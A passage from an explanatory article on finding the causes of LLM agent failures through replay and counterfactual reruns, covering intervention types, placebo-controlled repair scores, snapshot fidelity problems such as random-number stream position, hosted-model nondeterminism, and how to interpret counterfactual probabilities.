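Shah tested the method only on synthetic processes with a known cause of failure. In a three-step process, the software correctly identified the middle step as decisive. Another process failed only if two steps both went wrong. The software gave those steps values of 0.44 and 0.45, and the exact total was 0.91, as in the hotel example. These tests show that the calculations work, but not how accurately the method would diagnose a real agent's failure over sixty steps.

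### Changes that test different sources

Redrawing an action is one of five changes that Causal Agent Replay supports. The investigator can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model from a chosen step onwards. Each helps test a different suspicion about the Lisbon run.

| Change | Example | What a different outcome suggests |
|---|---|---|
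| Redraw the action | Ask again for the choice between Hotels A and B | The choice depended on chance |
| Force an action | Make the agent open Hotel C's terms | The agent failed because it didn't check |
| Replace an observation | Return a confirmation where the tool had reported that Hotel A was full | The failure depended on the rival customer |
| Edit the history | Add the current cancellation rule, or remove the old note about parking | The agent relied on an outdated fact |
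| Switch the model | Continue with a model trained after the rule changed | The old model's knowledge or behaviour mattered |

None of these changes perfectly isolates one cause. Redrawing the action tests sampling and inference nondeterminism together unless the investigator controls the server. Switching to a newer model is the weakest test in the table because the newer model differs from the old one in much more than its knowledge of hotel rules.

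Replacing an observation can also create a situation that could never have existed. If the agent reads that it has booked Hotel A but the hotel's system has no reservation, a later lookup will contradict the edited history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore distinguish the effect of what the agent was shown from the full effect of the rival's booking. An investigator can test the first by editing only the history. To test the second, they have to go back to before the booking happened and remove it from both the environment and the history.

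### Comparing a repair with a placebo

A rerun gives the agent another chance, and it may succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with the diagnosis. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure this with a placebo. A model reads the log of a failed run, names one step and proposes a different action for it. The software restores the environment to just before that step, executes the new action and lets the original agent finish the task five times. For the placebo, it does exactly the same with the agent's original action. The score, called causal repair, is the difference:

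$$\text{repair} = \frac{\text{successes with the new action}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes with the original action}}{5}$$

The tasks take place in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. Thirteen models diagnosed 62 failed runs that averaged 66 steps each. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort in this comparison. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 47.4 at its highest effort.

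When the software replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step as a placebo, the agent went on to succeed in 27.7% of continuations. Without the placebo, researchers could have credited these successes to a useless diagnosis.

In one run, the result depended heavily on which step was changed. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email to them was missing or incomplete. Nine of the thirteen models corrected the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent then failed all five times, although it succeeded three times with its original refund. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes against none.

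Changing any one of several steps can therefore repair the same run, and Canale and Soulis stress that a successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the original cause. In the Lisbon task, forcing the agent to book Hotel A would repair the run whether the mistake came from an unlucky draw, a rounding difference or an old cancellation rule. To find the source, an investigator needs a change that affects only one of these possible causes, such as adding the current rule.

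Diagnoses also vary between runs. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them. Its average score across all the failures changed by 3.5 points, but its score on an individual failure changed by 21 points on average. Someone investigating a single incident should therefore ask for several diagnoses and test each one.

ReplayRCA doesn't cover failures caused by one unlucky draw. Canale and Soulis kept a failed run only if the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and rarely succeeded when the software replayed the run from its first irreversible action. They excluded the other runs because the effect of a repair is hard to measure when the agent often recovers without one. Frequent recovery with the placebo is still useful to an investigator because it suggests that the failure depended on chance later in the run.

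### When the restored state is not the original state

All these methods assume that the software has restored the environment exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They took snapshots at 24 points and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a language model, so a model could not have caused any differences.

They restored each snapshot five times, each time starting the program with the original run's seed. The five copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but differed from the live run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time.

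The snapshot had left out the position of the random-number stream. If the live run had already used forty random numbers, for example, its next tool call would depend on the forty-first, but each restored copy would start again from the first. The copies therefore had the same tool failures as each other, but not the same ones as the live run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position as well, every difference disappeared. Replaying all the recorded actions from the beginning also worked, because it advanced the stream to the same position.

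Comparing restored copies with one another would have missed the error, and so would checking the final grade. The grade never differed because the script retried each failed call until it succeeded. A real agent might change its plan after an extra failure, but the experiment didn't test this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who uses replay to explain a failure should also report how often an unedited replay matched the live run.

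*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) looked for such problems in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps for payments, music and messages. The study took 71 failed runs by an agent based on GPT-4o and reran the agent's recorded code without calling a model. A replay passed if its printed output, database changes and test result all twice matched those of the original run.

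When Liu and Lu seeded the random-number generator once at the start, 42 of the 71 runs passed. When they reset it to the same seed before every step, 68 passed. Most of the gap came from text about when a login token would expire, which differed in 25 runs. When they ignored printed text and compared only the databases and verdicts, 66 runs passed with a single seeding and 70 with reseeding. The four remaining differences were real differences in the stored phone data, although the printed output and verdicts matched.

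A replay can pass every check and still be unsuitable for a what-if test. One run passed with both ways of seeding and produced identical final database tables. Liu and Lu then sent both copies a new command to email a password-reset code. The copies gave the same reply but stored different data, because their random-number streams were at different positions. In another test on this run, they logged out with the current login token and then tried an earlier one. In one copy the two tokens were the same, so logging out had disabled both. In the other, they could still use the earlier token to add a playlist. If an investigator had tested a repair that relied on that login, the result would have depended on which copy they used.

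The study covers an old version of one environment and doesn't measure how often such differences would change a diagnosis. Its results suggest that the check should depend on the question. Matching databases may be enough to confirm how a run ended, but continuing the run with new actions also requires matching login tokens, random-number generator positions and anything else those actions use.

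### Replays that nobody can run

An investigator who used a hosted model may not be able to reproduce the output of even one call. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model at temperature 1, and none of four comparable calls gave the same output, whereas all 34 did on a server they controlled. Four calls are very few, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed, but batch effects could cause mismatches even at temperature zero.

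Causal Agent Replay can tolerate this because it compares the shares of bad outcomes over many reruns. The probabilities must stay the same, but the tokens can differ, so an updated model is a bigger problem than an ignored seed. Proving that a rounding difference caused one particular booking is much harder, because the provider won't have kept a record for the customer of the other requests in the original batch. The investigator can show that the two hotels were nearly tied and that greedy decoding was on, which makes it possible, and perhaps likely, that rounding changed the choice.

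Actions with lasting effects also make reruns difficult. An email can't be recalled once it is sent, and rerunning a hotel booking twenty times would mean paying twenty times. Shah excludes real tools with such effects and uses simulated ones. A simulator can return the logged replies as long as the agent repeats its recorded actions. If a rerun opens a page the original agent never visited, the log has no reply for it, so the simulator's designer has to supply one. The result then depends partly on the designer's guess about what the page contained.

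### What this run would have done

The customer might ask whether this run would have booked a different hotel if the prompt had contained the current cancellation rule and every random draw had been the same. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, shows that knowing a model's probabilities isn't enough to answer such questions.

Suppose the model chooses between two hotels with equal probability, both with the original prompt and with a slightly edited one. The software makes the choice by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. In one version of the software, a number below 0.5 selects Hotel A with either prompt. In another version, it selects Hotel A with the original prompt and Hotel B with the edited one. Both versions choose each hotel with 50% probability under either prompt, so we couldn't distinguish them by repeating ordinary runs. But if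 the original run chose Hotel B, the same random number with the edited prompt would certainly have produced B again in the first version and A in the second.

Real software does use one particular method, and an investigator who knew it and had the seed could work out its answer. Beckers objects that this answer would depend on irrelevant details. If the software takes its seed from the clock, for example, the answer could differ between a Tuesday run and a Wednesday run. Beckers prefers to treat the draws as truly random. The investigator then only has to run the model again with the edited prompt, and the answer is the resulting set of probabilities.

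Other researchers use a sampling method, based on the Gumbel distribution, that favours outcomes close to the original one. Beckers accepts that this can be useful, for instance to compare models with fewer samples. But it is poorly suited to explaining a failure, because it makes the agent more likely to repeat its original choice and so hides the effect of the edit.

Failure rates from reruns can show whether a missing rule caused a particular failure when the rates are extreme. If the Lisbon agent books Hotel C in every rerun with the original history and in none with the current rule added, the rule would almost certainly have prevented the failure. Less extreme rates leave more uncertainty. Suppose 40 of 100 runs fail without the rule and 30 of 100 fail with it. The rule would have prevented at least 10 of the 40 failures, and it could have prevented all 40 if adding it also made 30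 of the other 60 runs fail. The chance that the rule would have saved this customer's booking is therefore somewhere between 25% and 100%, and more reruns of the same kind can't narrow that range.
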